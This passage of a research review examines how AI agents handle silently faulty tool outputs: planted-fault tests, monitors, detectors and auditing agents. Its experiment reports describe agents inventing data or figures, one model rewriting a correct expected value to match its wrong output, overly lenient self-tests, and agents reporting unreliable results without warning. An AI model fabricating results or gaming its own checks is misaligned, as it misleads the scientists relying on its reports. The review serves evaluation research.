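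Agents may also fail to check because nobody asks them to. The standard prompts in these tests did not mention faulty tools, and some may have discouraged objections. Kraishan told agents to keep working toward the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly. Yang and colleagues required a final line containing only the answer. Agents could still give a warning elsewhere in the response, but they were not asked to. Missing instructions can't be the whole explanation, because the ToolMaze agents in the table above were warned about faulty tools and still recovered from only 28% of temporary silent faults.

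### What should carry over to scientific tools

Agents should also notice loud faults more often than silent ones when they use scientific tools, because this difference appeared across tests with different tools, tasks and scoring rules. Scientific programs also produce error messages for some failures but not others. An agent is therefore more likely to react to a message that a time limit has expired than to a false report that a calculation has converged. Kaynar and colleagues' finding that partial data is especially misleading should apply too, since half a table of measurements can look as complete as half a table of sales.

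Agents will probably also accept wrong numbers that have the right sign and roughly the right size. The wrong energy for B has both, and a model is less likely to produce the correct energy unaided than the correct answer to a sum. In Adeniji and colleagues' chemistry test, agents used 97% of the wrong values they retrieved. The tendency not to warn users is also likely to carry over. It appeared even when models had written down the correct value, so more knowledge of chemistry would not necessarily fix it.

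The override rates transfer less well to quantum chemistry because they cover only problems that a model can solve without the tool, and it can do hardly any quantum chemistry calculations that way. Excessive trust matters more in steps that the model could check itself, such as the subtraction or a unit conversion. The large difference between code results from a tool and from a user may also disappear, because a model that can't calculate the energy itself would need it whoever supplied it.

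The sizes of Yang and colleagues' code errors can't be reused directly either, because even the mildest would make the reaction energy absurd. An agent might accept the altered energy for B and object only when it sees the final result.

Recovery could be harder or easier with scientific tools. A ToolMaze agent can often switch to an equivalent tool, while a chemistry agent may need days of computing time to run a second calculation. But scientific programs often leave logs, dates and intermediate values that an agent can check. The search test removed the correct answer from the results, so its adoption rates may overstate how often agents would accept an error from a program whose output also contains evidence of that error.

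## Testing ways to make agents notice more

A planted-fault test can also show whether a remedy works. Suppose a chemist tells the agent to verify every energy before using it, and the agent then reports the correct −105 kilojoules per mole more often. The instruction may have made the agent more careful, but it probably also made the agent work longer. If the fault in B's energy occurs only once, any second calculation returns −80.200, whether or not the agent suspected anything.

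To separate these explanations, the evaluator runs every version of the agent on the same tasks, with the same faults and the same limits on steps and computing time. One version should do the whole task a second time, with no mention of errors. An agent given a checking instruction has to do better than both that version and the original agent.

Each version also needs to be tested with working tools, because a remedy can prevent wrong answers by stopping the agent from answering at all. Tao and Yin tried a rule under which the agent does each task twice and abstains if the results disagree. On 20 numerical tasks, no agent adopted a planted answer without checking it first. But when the tools worked, the agents succeeded on only 65% of the tasks, compared with 90% and 95% under two milder rules that required checks only some of the time.

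### ToxicBench and the ordinary second attempt

The case for this control comes from ToxicBench, Tao and Yin's benchmark of questions about small tables of sales, marketing, stock and clinic data. In one task, the agent has to find the store with the highest revenue. The tool's real output is Store B with $450,000, but the proxy changes the name to Store A. The amount is right, so checking whether it is plausible can't reveal the fault. To find it, the agent has to check the source table, which the proxy leaves intact.

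The faults did a lot of damage. The researchers ran 118 tasks with a GPT model in three agent frameworks, the programs that connect a model to its tools:

| Framework | Correct with working tools | Correct with a planted fault | Drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99 | 67 | 32 |
| smolagents | 98 | 59 | 39 |
| AutoGen | 92 | 66 | 26 |

The fault reached the agent in only 74% to 86% of these runs, so its effect when it did reach the agent was larger than the table shows.

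To compare remedies, Tao and Yin gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the same 118 tasks in four ways. The three remedies each used two runs and always reported the second run's answer. Each run could take up to ten steps and had the same cap on the length of each model response.

| Version | What the second run receives | Correct, clean | Correct, one-time fault | Seconds per faulted task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
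| Single attempt | No second run | 99 | 89 | 17 |
| Second attempt | The original question only | 99 | 100 | 36 |
| Checking instruction | The first answer, labeled as untrusted, and an instruction to check it against the source data | 92 | 90 | 34 |
| General checklist | The same, plus a list of things to check, such as units, filters, labels and sources | 98 | 97 | 40 |

*Percentages correct. The clean figures follow from the published rates for two groups of tasks. The checklist version also shows its list to the first run.*

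The ordinary second attempt gained 11 points over the single attempt (95% interval 6 to 17), and neither version that asked for checks did better. The checklist version gained 8 points over the single attempt. Without the ordinary second attempt for comparison, the researchers could easily have credited that gain to the checklist.

The checking instruction probably worked better than its automatic scores suggest. On the 20 faulted tasks that people scored, the checking instruction and the second attempt both reached 100%, the checklist 95% and the single attempt 80%. The evidence therefore shows no visible advantage for checking instructions over trying again, but it doesn't show that they are harmful.

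The second attempt worked so well because the proxy altered only one tool reply per task across both runs. Once the fault had occurred in the first run, the second received only correct data, so an agent could score 100% without ever noticing anything.

A smaller experiment, with 24 questions about public tables of penguins, cars and bicycle rentals, confirmed that accuracy depends heavily on the data the second run sees. When that data was correct, agents that started over were right in 48 of 48 runs, and agents that reviewed the earlier work were right in 47 of 48. When the researchers corrupted every copy of the value in question, neither group was right in any of its 48 runs.

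### When the check is wrong too

In another set of runs, the proxy altered every tool reply that matched the planted fault, so a repeated calculation usually returned the same wrong answer. Agents then adopted the planted answer in these shares of exposed runs:

| Tasks | Second attempt | Checking instruction | General checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 numerical tasks | 20 | 27 | 11 |
| 60 tasks about labels and meanings | 5 | 3 | 12 |
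| 13 tasks with several tables | 38 | 38 | 8 |

*Percentages. Every one of these adoptions came after a check.*

No version was best throughout. On the tasks with several tables, agents given the checklist adopted the planted answer in one of 13 runs instead of five, but they recovered the correct answer in only six, compared with seven for each of the other versions. The checklist mostly replaced the planted answer with other failures. On ten tasks that people scored, agents solved 80% with the second attempt and 70% with the checklist, but the sample is too small to show which works better.

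Most agents that adopted a fault after a check had also received corrupted data from the check. In 23 of the 101 cases, at least one check returned unaltered data, but the scorer could match that data to the correct answer in only one of those 23. In the rest, the unaltered data may have concerned something else.

A check catches a fault only if it tests the part that is wrong. In one task, the tool attributed a change of −0.145 to the control group when it belonged to the treatment group. Recalculating the change would have confirmed the number without revealing the wrong label. The agent with the checklist went back to the rows, saw which group they described and corrected the label.

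### A monitor that compares answers with tool output

Kaynar and colleagues added a second, stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to watch the agent. Once an error message has appeared, this monitor reviews each step and can advise the agent to stop repeating a hopeless call or to look for another source. It can intervene up to five times per run. When the agent submits an answer, the monitor applies up to four checks, the first three of them in ordinary code:

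1. **Grounding.** The code extracts the main values in the answer and objects if none of them appears in any tool output.
2. **Restating.** If the answer contains no value that the code can check, the agent has to state its result again.
3. **Recomputing.** For a sum, an average or a count, the code repeats the calculation from the rows that the agent retrieved and objects if the result differs. It does this before raising a grounding objection, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output.
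4. **Drift.** A language model checks whether the agent has answered a different question from the one in the task.

When the monitor objects, it sends the answer back with advice, and the agent may revise it once. In an early version, the monitor only asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones, so it was little better than a coin toss.

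| Outcome of faulted runs | No monitor | First three checks only | All four checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6 | 54.7 | 56.3 |
| Confident wrong answer | 17.3 | 13.4 | 10.8 |
| Honest failure | 37.1 | 31.9 | 33.0 |

*Percentages. Both versions of the monitor are pooled over four agents.*

The weakest agents gained the most. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 19% to 39% correct, and Llama-3.1-70B from 33% to 55%. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of confident wrong answers fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points.

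The monitor barely helped with partial data, the most dangerous fault in these tests. Confident wrong answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and with the code checks alone the rate was 40.7%. In 224 of the 324 partial-data runs, the monitor never acted because no error had appeared to activate it. The final checks can't catch this fault either. If a tool returns only half the sales, their sum still matches the rows the agent received. Similarly, if the chemistry agent received −80.260 for B and used a calculator to get +53, its answer would match the tool output even though that output was wrong. Catching such errors takes information from outside the tool's reply, such as a second calculation or a physical law like those that AutoMOOSE's Skeptic applies.

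The experiment also lacks the control that mattered in ToxicBench. The monitor made an average of 6.4 model calls per run, on top of the agent's 11 steps, and gave the agent another chance to answer. Some of the planted faults disappeared on half of the retries, so an ordinary second attempt might have produced part of the 10.7-point gain. Kaynar and colleagues also ran clean tasks with the monitor but published outcomes only for the faulted ones, so it is unclear how much the monitor hurts performance when nothing is wrong. They found that the recomputing step had rejected some correct answers, for example when the task asked for a total converted to another unit.

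A simpler remedy was a short instruction to report missing data and never invent a value. It cut confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 13.7% and hardly changed the rate of correct answers. Nearly all the improvement came on faults that returned an explicit error. With partial data, the rate of confident wrong answers did not fall (it went from 38% to 40%), since an agent can't report missing data it hasn't noticed.

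### Instructions, reliability labels and training

Yang and colleagues tested three instructions on six models. "Compare" told the agent to weigh tool output against its own knowledge and the limits of the task. "Verify" told it to investigate conflicts with further tool calls, and "disclose" told it to report conflicts and explain its answer.

| Instruction | Search: correct | Search: adoption | Sub-agent: correct | Sub-agent: adoption | Code: correct | Code: adoption |
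|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 75 | 68 | 39 | 100 | 40 |
| Compare | 91 | 68 | 64 | 29 | 100 | 31 |
| Verify | 94 | 70 | 70 | 35 | 100 | 30 |
| Disclose | 93 | 72 | 66 | 38 | 100 | 39 |

*Percentages. "Correct" refers to runs with working tools and "adoption" to runs with plausible planted errors.*

Comparing reduced adoption of the planted errors most for search and for the sub-agent, but it also lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points when those tools worked. Verifying did not lower accuracy. Because the planted errors persisted when agents repeated a search or reran their code, these gains are less likely than ToxicBench's to come from a second call that happened to succeed. The gains are still modest, since agents adopted about two thirds of the planted search errors even with the best instruction.

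For a chemist, the instruction to verify is the more promising of the two. A model can compare a tool's wrong sum with its own answer, but it has no value of its own for the energy of B to compare with the tool's.

Yang and colleagues also attached labels to corrupted search results and told agents to take them into account. Average adoption was 75.4% without labels, 70.3% with the label "Low" reliability and 74.9% with "High". The 4.6-point difference between the two labels is the best estimate of the effect of a label's content, because the agents had the same instruction in both cases. Naming a source such as Wikipedia or Reddit made little difference. Someone also has to know which results are unreliable before labeling them, and a program that silently returns a wrong energy gives no sign that its result is unreliable.

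Training on search tasks did not solve the problem. The most consistent method used pairs of responses to the same corrupted result and trained three models to prefer the one that did not rely on it. Adoption of corrupted results fell in all three models. The largest drop was 4.7 points, for Qwen3-30B, which also lost 1.7 points of accuracy when tool results were correct. Training on examples of successful runs reduced accuracy in every model. Rewarding correct answers preserved accuracy fairly well but increased adoption in two of the three.

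In the code task, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the models' internal activity whether the first tool result was correct or corrupted. The information was therefore present even when the models adopted the wrong number, although the classifier might have relied partly on superficial signs, such as odd decimal places. When the researchers pushed the activity in the direction associated with corrupted results, the models generally adopted wrong numbers less often. But the strongest push made all three models less accurate even when the tool output was correct.

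### Attaching a notice to a suspicious result

Other remedies inspect each tool result as it arrives. *Outcome Monitors* describes a detector that learns rules from clean runs of other tasks, for example that a price is always positive or that a delivery date never precedes the order date. If a result breaks a rule, the detector leaves the result unchanged but adds a notice naming the broken rule and listing other tools the agent could use. The agent can ignore the notice.

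In the main experiment, four models attempted the same 80 ToolMaze tasks with and without the notices. They completed 35 of 320 faulted runs (10.9%) without the notices and 90 (28.1%) with them. Of the paired runs, 62 succeeded only with the notices and 7 succeeded only without them.

These gains may have little to do with noticing the fault. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers removed parts of the notice and compared the results on 114 pairs of runs. A warning without the list of alternative tools did no better than no notice, and restoring the list added 11.4 points. Explaining which rule the result had broken made no detectable difference, although the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about 18 points. The agents seem to have needed directions to another tool more than an explanation of the fault.

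On clean tasks, agents completed 74 of 114 runs both with and without the detector. Five runs succeeded only with the detector and five only without it, and the detector sent 16 false notices. At the least favorable ends of the confidence intervals, the notices would help overall only if at least about a third of tasks contained a fault. At the central estimates, they do no net harm at any fault rate.

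The detector also cannot warn about faults that break none of its rules. In tests with faults copied from real incidents, it caught about 46% of them, and its notices did not increase the number of completed tasks. In chemistry, such a detector could easily flag a calculation labeled "converged" whose energy was still falling, but it would miss the value −80.260 because that breaks no rule.

The notices worked better than a separate model that reviewed each tool call before the agent made it. The reviewer raised completion by 3.75 points, compared with 15 for the notices on the same tasks, and added 498% to the cost, compared with 7%. But it reviewed the calls before there was any faulty output to notice, so this result doesn't rule out that a model reviewing the output would do better.

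### Agents assigned to find errors

Models do far better when finding errors is their only task. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) introduces CRED, a classification of errors in economics papers that evaluate public policies, and a benchmark based on it. With one error per paper, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol found 99% of the errors, compared with about 30% for the first reasoning models some eighteen months earlier.

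Detection fell when a paper contained several errors, and the models' confidence scores were too unreliable to show when a person should step in. A system that finds nearly every error could still give an economist many false ones to check, and the 99% detection rate has no matching false-alarm rate because Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott assessed the validity of reported errors with an older model, Codex 5.5.

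The audit test in *DiscoveryAgent* counts both missed errors and false alarms. The researchers took 50 claims from a research agent's report on variable stars and altered 25 to make the results look better. An auditing agent then searched the full record of the research for contradictions. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, the average F1 score was 0.965 out of 1. With 25 altered claims, that means roughly two mistakes in total, so the auditor wrongly flagged at most about 7% of the unaltered claims. Without the research record, the score fell to 0.268. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.667, so the auditor must have missed most of the alterations when it had only the report.

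The auditors also helped human reviewers. In the experiment mentioned earlier, each group of four had one hour. With the audit agent, 14 of 33 reported findings matched a planted error, compared with 1 of 21 without it. The assisted group's other 19 findings aren't necessarily false alarms, since the paper may have contained errors nobody planted. But even the assisted reviewers found only 3.5 planted errors each on average.

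Half of the claims in the audit test were false. Errors are rarer in ordinary work, so a larger share of the auditor's warnings would be false alarms there. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that detect invented citations, shows how large this effect can be. At a realistic rate of 2% invented citations, more than 95% of the flags from some checkers are false alarms. This happens, for example, when a checker catches every invented citation but also flags about 39% of the real ones.

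These results don't carry over to an agent in the middle of a chemistry task, even if it runs on the same model. An assigned reviewer is told that errors are likely and can use its whole budget to look for them. The chemistry agent is asked for a reaction energy, and each check delays the answer. Sun and colleagues found the same difference on a small scale with a broken calculator.

An agent assigned to check results may not use its tools to do so, either. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) compares Claude Code with SKEPTHICAL, a system that runs calculations or looks up sources for every claim it checks. Claude Code had the same tools but used them on only a fraction of the cases, and it never opened the mathematics program that its instructions recommended. Running fixed checks on every result is therefore a useful alternative to letting the agent decide when to use its tools.

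The available evidence also differs. In the *DiscoveryAgent* test, the record of the research was correct and the claims were altered afterwards, so an auditor could find each error by comparing the two. A faulty tool, however, puts the wrong value into the record itself. An auditor would find −80.260 in the chemistry agent's trace, confirm that the subtraction gives +53 and approve the report, unless it also repeated the calculation for B. To measure the effect of the assignment alone, an evaluator could give two agents the same persistent fault, tools and budget, then ask one to calculate the reaction energy and the other to find any errors in the calculation.

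## How well planted faults stand in for natural errors

Evaluators plant faults to learn how an agent will handle natural errors. The results can mislead them if the agent misses planted faults at a different rate than natural errors, or if the test ranks agents and remedies in the wrong order. A wrong ranking is worse, because an evaluator who misjudges only the rate can still choose the better agent.

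### Errors that begin with the agent

In a typical planted-fault test, the tool returns something wrong in response to a correct request, but in scientific work the request itself is often wrong. Suppose the chemistry agent gives molecule B the wrong electric charge. The program correctly calculates the energy of a different species, and the agent sees a log with no errors and a valid result. If the agent keeps using that charge, repeating the calculation or trying a second method will seem to confirm the wrong energy.

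*OSWorld-Science* contains several other errors like the misnamed settings that a solver ignored. In one astronomy task, agents had to count the X-rays from a quasar inside a circle with a radius of 5 arcseconds. MiniMax-M3 left out the arcsecond mark, so the software used a radius of 5 pixels. The circle covered 80 pixels instead of 326, and the agent submitted 1,394.34 counts instead of 1,424.92. The software had printed the 80-pixel figure, but the agent still described the region as a 5-arcsecond circle.

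Eleven agents submitted answers to another astronomy task, which asked for the brightness of a source over time. Five of them replaced or overrode the software's corrections for exposure and background, and all five got the brightness wrong. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra had both seen a warning that suggested a more suitable option, but they divided by the nominal length of each time interval and ignored the moments when the detector couldn't record. Their values were 1.3% too low.

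*Plausible but Wrong* (Rawat and Flek, 2026) measured how often such errors occur in CMBAgent, a system of agents for astrophysics. Fourteen of the tasks used CAMB, a program that predicts properties of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, and the system attempted each task ten times. Without CAMB's documentation, about 47% of attempts ran successfully with roughly correct settings but produced wrong numbers. With the documentation, the average score rose from 0.15 to 0.85 out of 1. Even then, most attempts at one task left out a single option, which made the results wrong by a factor of about 100,000. These tests used GPT-4o-mini, a very old model, so the 47% is weak evidence about current agents, but the newer agents in *OSWorld-Science* still made the same type of mistake.

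Rawat and Flek also gave CMBAgent four longer research problems. In one, it had to estimate the mass of the dark matter around a galaxy. Its five estimates differed by a factor of up to about 800, and three attempts gave physically implausible values for how concentrated the dark matter was. CMBAgent mentioned an oddly shaped plot in one attempt, but it did not warn in any of the five that the result was unreliable.

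In another problem, the system had to calculate the universe's expansion rate from supernova data that, according to Rawat and Flek, can't determine it. All four completed attempts reported a value without mentioning this limitation, which was the real failure. Rawat and Flek also fault the system for adding the expansion rate to the calculation without permission, but this criticism is unfair because they asked for it in their prompt. Tests that only corrupt tool output would leave out this case, because the flaw was in the request.

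Agents can also overlook natural errors that leave obvious clues. In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce the numerical results of 30 physics papers by writing the code from scratch. The best agent, running GPT-5.3-Codex, averaged 78% for understanding the methods but only 21% for the accuracy of its data. In an electrodynamics task, an agent's programs finished without an error message but produced no output. In another task, a missing factor of *i* (the square root of −1) turned every value in an array of results into "not a number".

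According to Qiu and colleagues, agents almost never traced such signs back to their cause. Some instead made up data in the required format. The paper gives examples of these failures but doesn't count them, so it gives no detection rate to compare with those from planted faults.

### Checks that share the mistake

An agent that misunderstands a task may repeat the misunderstanding in its checks. In one *OSWorld-Science* task, Claude Fable 5.1 had to align a radar image with an ordinary photograph of the same area. It reported an average error of about 2.8 pixels, measured at the same four points it had used to fit the alignment. At 104 independent points, the error was 216 pixels.

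*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* studies this problem in finite element code, which divides a structure into small pieces to calculate how it deforms. The agents could test their code before submitting it. Six models in two agent frameworks submitted 926 programs, of which 249 (27%) were wrong. Three language models classified the weaknesses in the agents' checks, and a fourth settled the 145 cases where they disagreed.

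| Weakness | Share of the 249 failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests covered too few cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a solver only on a cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
| The agent relied on general properties | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 treated symmetry and similar properties as proof that its formulas were right |
| The tests shared an error with the code | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in both |
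| The agent explained away a discrepancy | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its wrong output |
| The agent changed the code after testing it | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna altered a formula and submitted it without another test |
| The test was too lenient | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected result, so an answer of zero would have passed |

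*One failure can have several weaknesses.*

Shared errors are a serious limitation of planted-fault tests, but the judges found them in fewer than a third of these failures. Agents more often tested too few cases or trusted checks that were too general, and a planted fault could expose both habits. The table leaves out every error the agents caught and fixed before submitting, so it doesn't show how often their checks worked.

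In the same study, fifteen models also wrote tests for the same kinds of program without being able to run them. The researchers then tried each test on a correct program and on programs with planted bugs, and counted it as a success only if it accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate, at 82.6%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored only 49.9%, although it was the best at writing the programs themselves, with 87.1% correct on a single attempt.

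The researchers then had one of these two models write code and the other test it without seeing the source or the first model's reasoning. When Astra wrote and Fable tested, 6 of 85 submissions were wrong. When Fable wrote and Astra tested, 10 of 85 were wrong. Judging by the earlier scores, the second pairing should have done better, because Fable was the better programmer and Astra the better tester.

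The gap between 6 and 10 could easily be due to chance, and the testers in these pairs could run the code and improve their tests. Still, these results show no sign that a model's score on planted bugs predicts how well it catches another model's natural ones. According to the paper, the planted-bug score also doesn't directly measure whether agents can find errors in their own code.

A separate tester can catch some errors that the programmer's own checks miss. Fable's first version of one program differed from a known solution by only about 10⁻¹¹. Astra then shifted the edges of the structure and found that a point in the middle did not move with them. Fable traced the problem to a wrong derivative. The study doesn't isolate the benefit of using two agents, because it includes no runs of either model alone with the same tools and budget.

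Evaluators can imitate shared mistakes by planting the misunderstanding instead of the wrong output. For example, they could put the wrong charge for B in a tool's manual and leave the correct one in the chemist's notes. The agent would then expect the wrong result, much as it would after its own mistake. Xu and colleagues' altered procedures and tool descriptions come close to this, although an agent may be less sure of something it has read than of something it has worked out itself.

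### Different clues

An edited reply may contradict the raw output, which still gives −80.200 for B. If the program had converged to the wrong electronic state, the wrong energy would appear throughout the output, so the planted fault would be easier to notice than the natural one.

Planted faults can also be harder to notice than natural errors. A calculation that goes wrong naturally may produce warnings, take an unusual amount of time or leave strange values elsewhere in the output. An evaluator who changes one number in a clean output creates none of these signs, and one who replaces "not converged" with "converged" removes an existing sign. We therefore can't say in general whether planted faults are easier or harder to notice.

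One solution is to plant the cause of an error and let the real program generate the effects. The evaluator could replace the structure file for B with that of an isomer, or loosen the convergence limit. The output would then contain whatever clues the program normally produces. This takes more computing time, and the evaluator has less control over how wrong the final energy will be.

But evaluators can only plant failures they know about. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, studied natural failures in commercial web services that agents use for tasks such as searching for people or companies. They sent four requests to one such service:

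| Job level requested | Company size requested | Records returned |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | Not specified | 160,884 |

The service reported success every time, even though it didn't recognize "vice_president" and ignored the company size limit when the range from 51 to 200 employees was written with a hyphen instead of a comma. With the hyphen, it returned 160,884 records, the same number as with no size limit. An agent could easily report those people as working at companies of the requested size.

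All 111 bad requests produced an error message when the service published its rules in a form that software could check, but 44 of 61 failed silently when the rules were only in written descriptions. Many of the tools that Singh and colleagues examined have similar silent failures, so the problem isn't limited to commercial services.

Li and colleagues then gave 12 models ordinary tasks that were likely to trigger these failures. In 94 of 192 runs, the last response contained no records. Agents retried with another value in only 11 of these 94 runs, and none of the retries recovered data. In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no matching records existed, and in 12% it invented a figure.

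The failed retries don't show that the agents were careless. Several tried "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity" when the service accepted only "it". They had no way to know this, because the description gave only one of at least 17 accepted terms. A careful agent could have removed the filter to see whether the database had any records. One agent did this and found 42.6 million records, but then tried another term. The rate of false statements to users is therefore better evidence of poor judgment than the recovery rate of zero.

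These results come from a few services that Li and colleagues chose because they cause trouble, so the rates don't apply to typical tool calls. The researchers also disclose that they are affiliated with the company that runs the platform they used to reach the services.

They argue that simulated tools can't exhibit failures of this kind, because a simulator bases its responses on documentation that doesn't mention them. That is a good reason to study real services, but testers can still plant such a failure once someone has found it. For example, a proxy can easily ignore a filter and return all the records. Failures that nobody has discovered yet are a harder problem, because a catalogue of planted faults will always omit them.

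### Faults are rarer in ordinary use

A test may contain a fault in half of its runs, while a chemist may use a tool for weeks without meeting one. As the earlier scoring example showed, most alarms can be false when faults are rare. In general, if a share *b* of outputs is faulty, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate,

share of alarms that are true = d × b / [d × b + f × (1 − b)].

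Suppose an agent detects 70% of faults and raises false alarms on 20% of sound outputs. If 2% of outputs are faulty, a chemist who investigates every alarm will find a real fault about 7% of the time (0.014 / (0.014 + 0.196)).

| Share of outputs that are faulty | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| 50% | 78% |
| 27% | 56% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 2% | 7% |
| 0.8% | 3% |

*For an agent with 70% detection and 20% false alarms.*

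Which row applies depends on what counts as a fault. The detector in *Outcome Monitors* flagged 0.8% of the responses it checked from public tools, which suggests that tools in ordinary use rarely fail in obvious ways. But 27% of the finite element programs that agents submitted were wrong. Those tasks were deliberately difficult, so the rate should be lower in routine work, though agents' own mistakes may still be much more common than broken tools.

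Evaluators can correct for this without making faults rare in the test. They can plant a fault in half of the runs, report the detection and false-alarm rates separately, and let users apply the formula to their own work. This assumes that both rates stay the same when faults are rare. An agent that starts each run with no memory of earlier ones can't learn from them that faults are common, but it might become more suspicious if it meets several faults in a single run.

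By the same calculation, an agent that detects 70% of faults when 2% of outputs are faulty must flag no more than about 1.4% of correct outputs for at least half of its alarms to be true. An evaluator would need about 210 clean runs with no false alarms to be 95% confident of a rate that low. Huang and colleagues gave each model only eight clean datasets, which is too few to confirm a low false-alarm rate, though their test can reveal a very high one.

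### Agents that suspect a test

An agent might also behave differently because it thinks someone is testing it. It may expect tricks and check more carefully than it would for a chemist. Sun and colleagues' short warning about the calculator raised GPT-3.5's score by 30 points, so an agent's expectations can have a large effect. But an agent could also decide that an odd value is part of an artificial exercise and use it without comment.

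An agent that is equally suspicious of every task will probably raise more false alarms too, and the evaluator can see this by comparing clean and faulty runs. Clean runs don't help if the fault itself reveals that the task is a test, for example because a well-known program suddenly returns an absurd number. Small errors in realistic tasks are less likely to reveal this.

LIGO's scientists dealt with suspicion by telling the analysts that there might be no fake signals. An evaluator could measure the effect of suspicion by telling a random half of the agents that some tools may contain planted faults. If this hardly changes their behavior, unspoken suspicion probably matters little too. Searching the traces for remarks about being tested is also worthwhile, but an agent may not write such thoughts down.

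### What software testers found

Software testers have studied a similar question since long before language models could use tools. To judge how good a set of tests is, they make many copies of a program, each with one small artificial bug, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. They call these copies mutants and count how many the tests catch. The count is useful only if tests that catch many mutants also catch many real bugs.

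In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (2005), Andrews, Briand and Labiche compared planted faults with known faults in eight programs. For each program, they drew 5,000 random sets of 100 test cases. They then compared the share of mutants (copies of the program with a planted fault) that each set caught with the share of known faults it caught. The two shares were similar for Space, a program written for the European Space Agency, where the known faults were real.

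The other seven programs contained faults that people had planted by hand. These were harder to catch than the mutants, and apparently harder than real faults too. One likely reason is that the people who planted them had discarded faults that many tests could catch. An evaluator who keeps only the planted faults that strong agents miss would repeat this mistake and make agents look worse than they are. Only one of the eight programs had real faults, so the evidence that mutants resemble real faults was weak.

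*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) used a much larger set of real faults, 357 that developers had fixed in five open-source programs. Test sets that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, even when the researchers accounted for how much of the code the tests ran.

For 73% of the real faults, the tests that exposed the fault also caught additional mutants. Another 10% would have needed stronger mutants or new kinds of mutant. The remaining 17% had no suitable counterpart, often because the repair had replaced an algorithm or removed code. A small change to one line of code, or to one energy value in a tool's output, can't easily imitate a poor choice of method.

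In later work, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) compared software test sets of the same size and found only weak correlations between catching planted faults and catching real ones (*Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*). Comparing sets of different sizes can make the connection look stronger than it is, because larger sets catch more faults of both kinds. Still, the researchers found that the sets that caught the most planted faults also caught significantly more real faults than random sets of the same size.

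An agent that makes 50 tool calls may catch more planted faults and more natural errors than one that makes five, simply because it looks at more data. A correlation between the two detection rates would then be little help in judging which agent is better at recognizing a wrong result. Evaluators would have to compare agents with similar numbers of calls or similar computing budgets.

The software evidence supports using artificial faults to compare methods, but not using the detection rate to predict how often natural errors will be caught. This evidence probably applies only in part to AI agents. Unlike a fixed set of software tests, an agent can suspect that it is being evaluated. It also often has to check a result that depends on its own earlier mistake, whereas software tests can be written by someone other than the programmer.

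### What planting still offers

Planting faults has three practical advantages over using natural errors. First, the evaluator already knows the correct value. Researchers found the 249 wrong finite element programs by comparing them with reference programs, but a chemist who asks for a new reaction energy has no such reference.

Planting also makes rare faults practical to study. By the formula given earlier, an evaluator needs about 170 exposed runs per agent to distinguish an agent that catches 60% of errors from one that catches 45%. If the error occurs naturally in 2% of runs, collecting 170 cases takes about 8,500 runs. Planting one fault per run reduces this to 170 runs, plus a few to replace those in which the agent never makes the relevant call.

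An evaluator who randomly chooses which runs receive a fault can measure the harm it causes by comparing runs with and without it. Natural errors are more common in hard tasks, so the same comparison would mix the harm from the error with the difficulty of the task.

Removing a natural fault can sometimes provide the same causal evidence as planting one. Li and colleagues did this by adding the list of accepted terms to a tool's machine-readable description. The agents' requests failed silently in all 88 cases before the change and in none of the 89 cases afterwards. This is strong evidence about a natural fault, but the method only works if the evaluator already understands the fault and can repair it.

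### A study that would compare them directly

No published study appears to have scored the same agents on matched planted and natural errors in scientific tools. Sun and colleagues tested both kinds, but with different tasks and partly different models. A better comparison could work like this:

1. Run several agents on tasks with known answers, such as the published excitation energies that Lee and Rondinelli used. Check every result, including those that raised no alarm, because a collection of errors that somebody happened to notice would leave out the subtlest ones.
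2. Ask two experts to find the first wrong output in each failed run, its cause, and the evidence that the agent could have used to catch it.
3. For each natural error, plant a fault in a clean run of the same task. It should change the same quantity by about the same amount and leave similar evidence.
4. Save each run just before the wrong output arrives. Let every agent continue from there, sometimes with the natural error, sometimes with the planted one and sometimes with correct output.
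5. Ask people who don't know which errors are natural to score the traces.

Some of the natural errors should come from the agent's own earlier work and some from another agent's. If an agent catches another agent's wrong charge much more often than its own, the shared misunderstanding matters a lot. If it catches both equally often, errors planted in tool output may be a better substitute for natural errors than the finite element results suggest.

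A study comparing planted faults with natural errors should report how much agents' detection rates differ between the two, as well as how the agents rank on each. Suppose agents catch 60% of planted faults and 30% of natural errors. If the gap is similar for every agent, the test with planted faults overstates how often they notice natural errors but still identifies the best agent. If the ranking changes, that test is a poor way to choose an agent for the laboratory.

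With only a dozen agents, a correlation below about 0.58 between detection rates for planted and natural errors would not be statistically distinguishable from zero. Testing a remedy would be more efficient, because each agent can be compared with itself. The evaluator could add the same checking instruction to half of each agent's runs and see whether it helps as much with natural errors as with planted ones.
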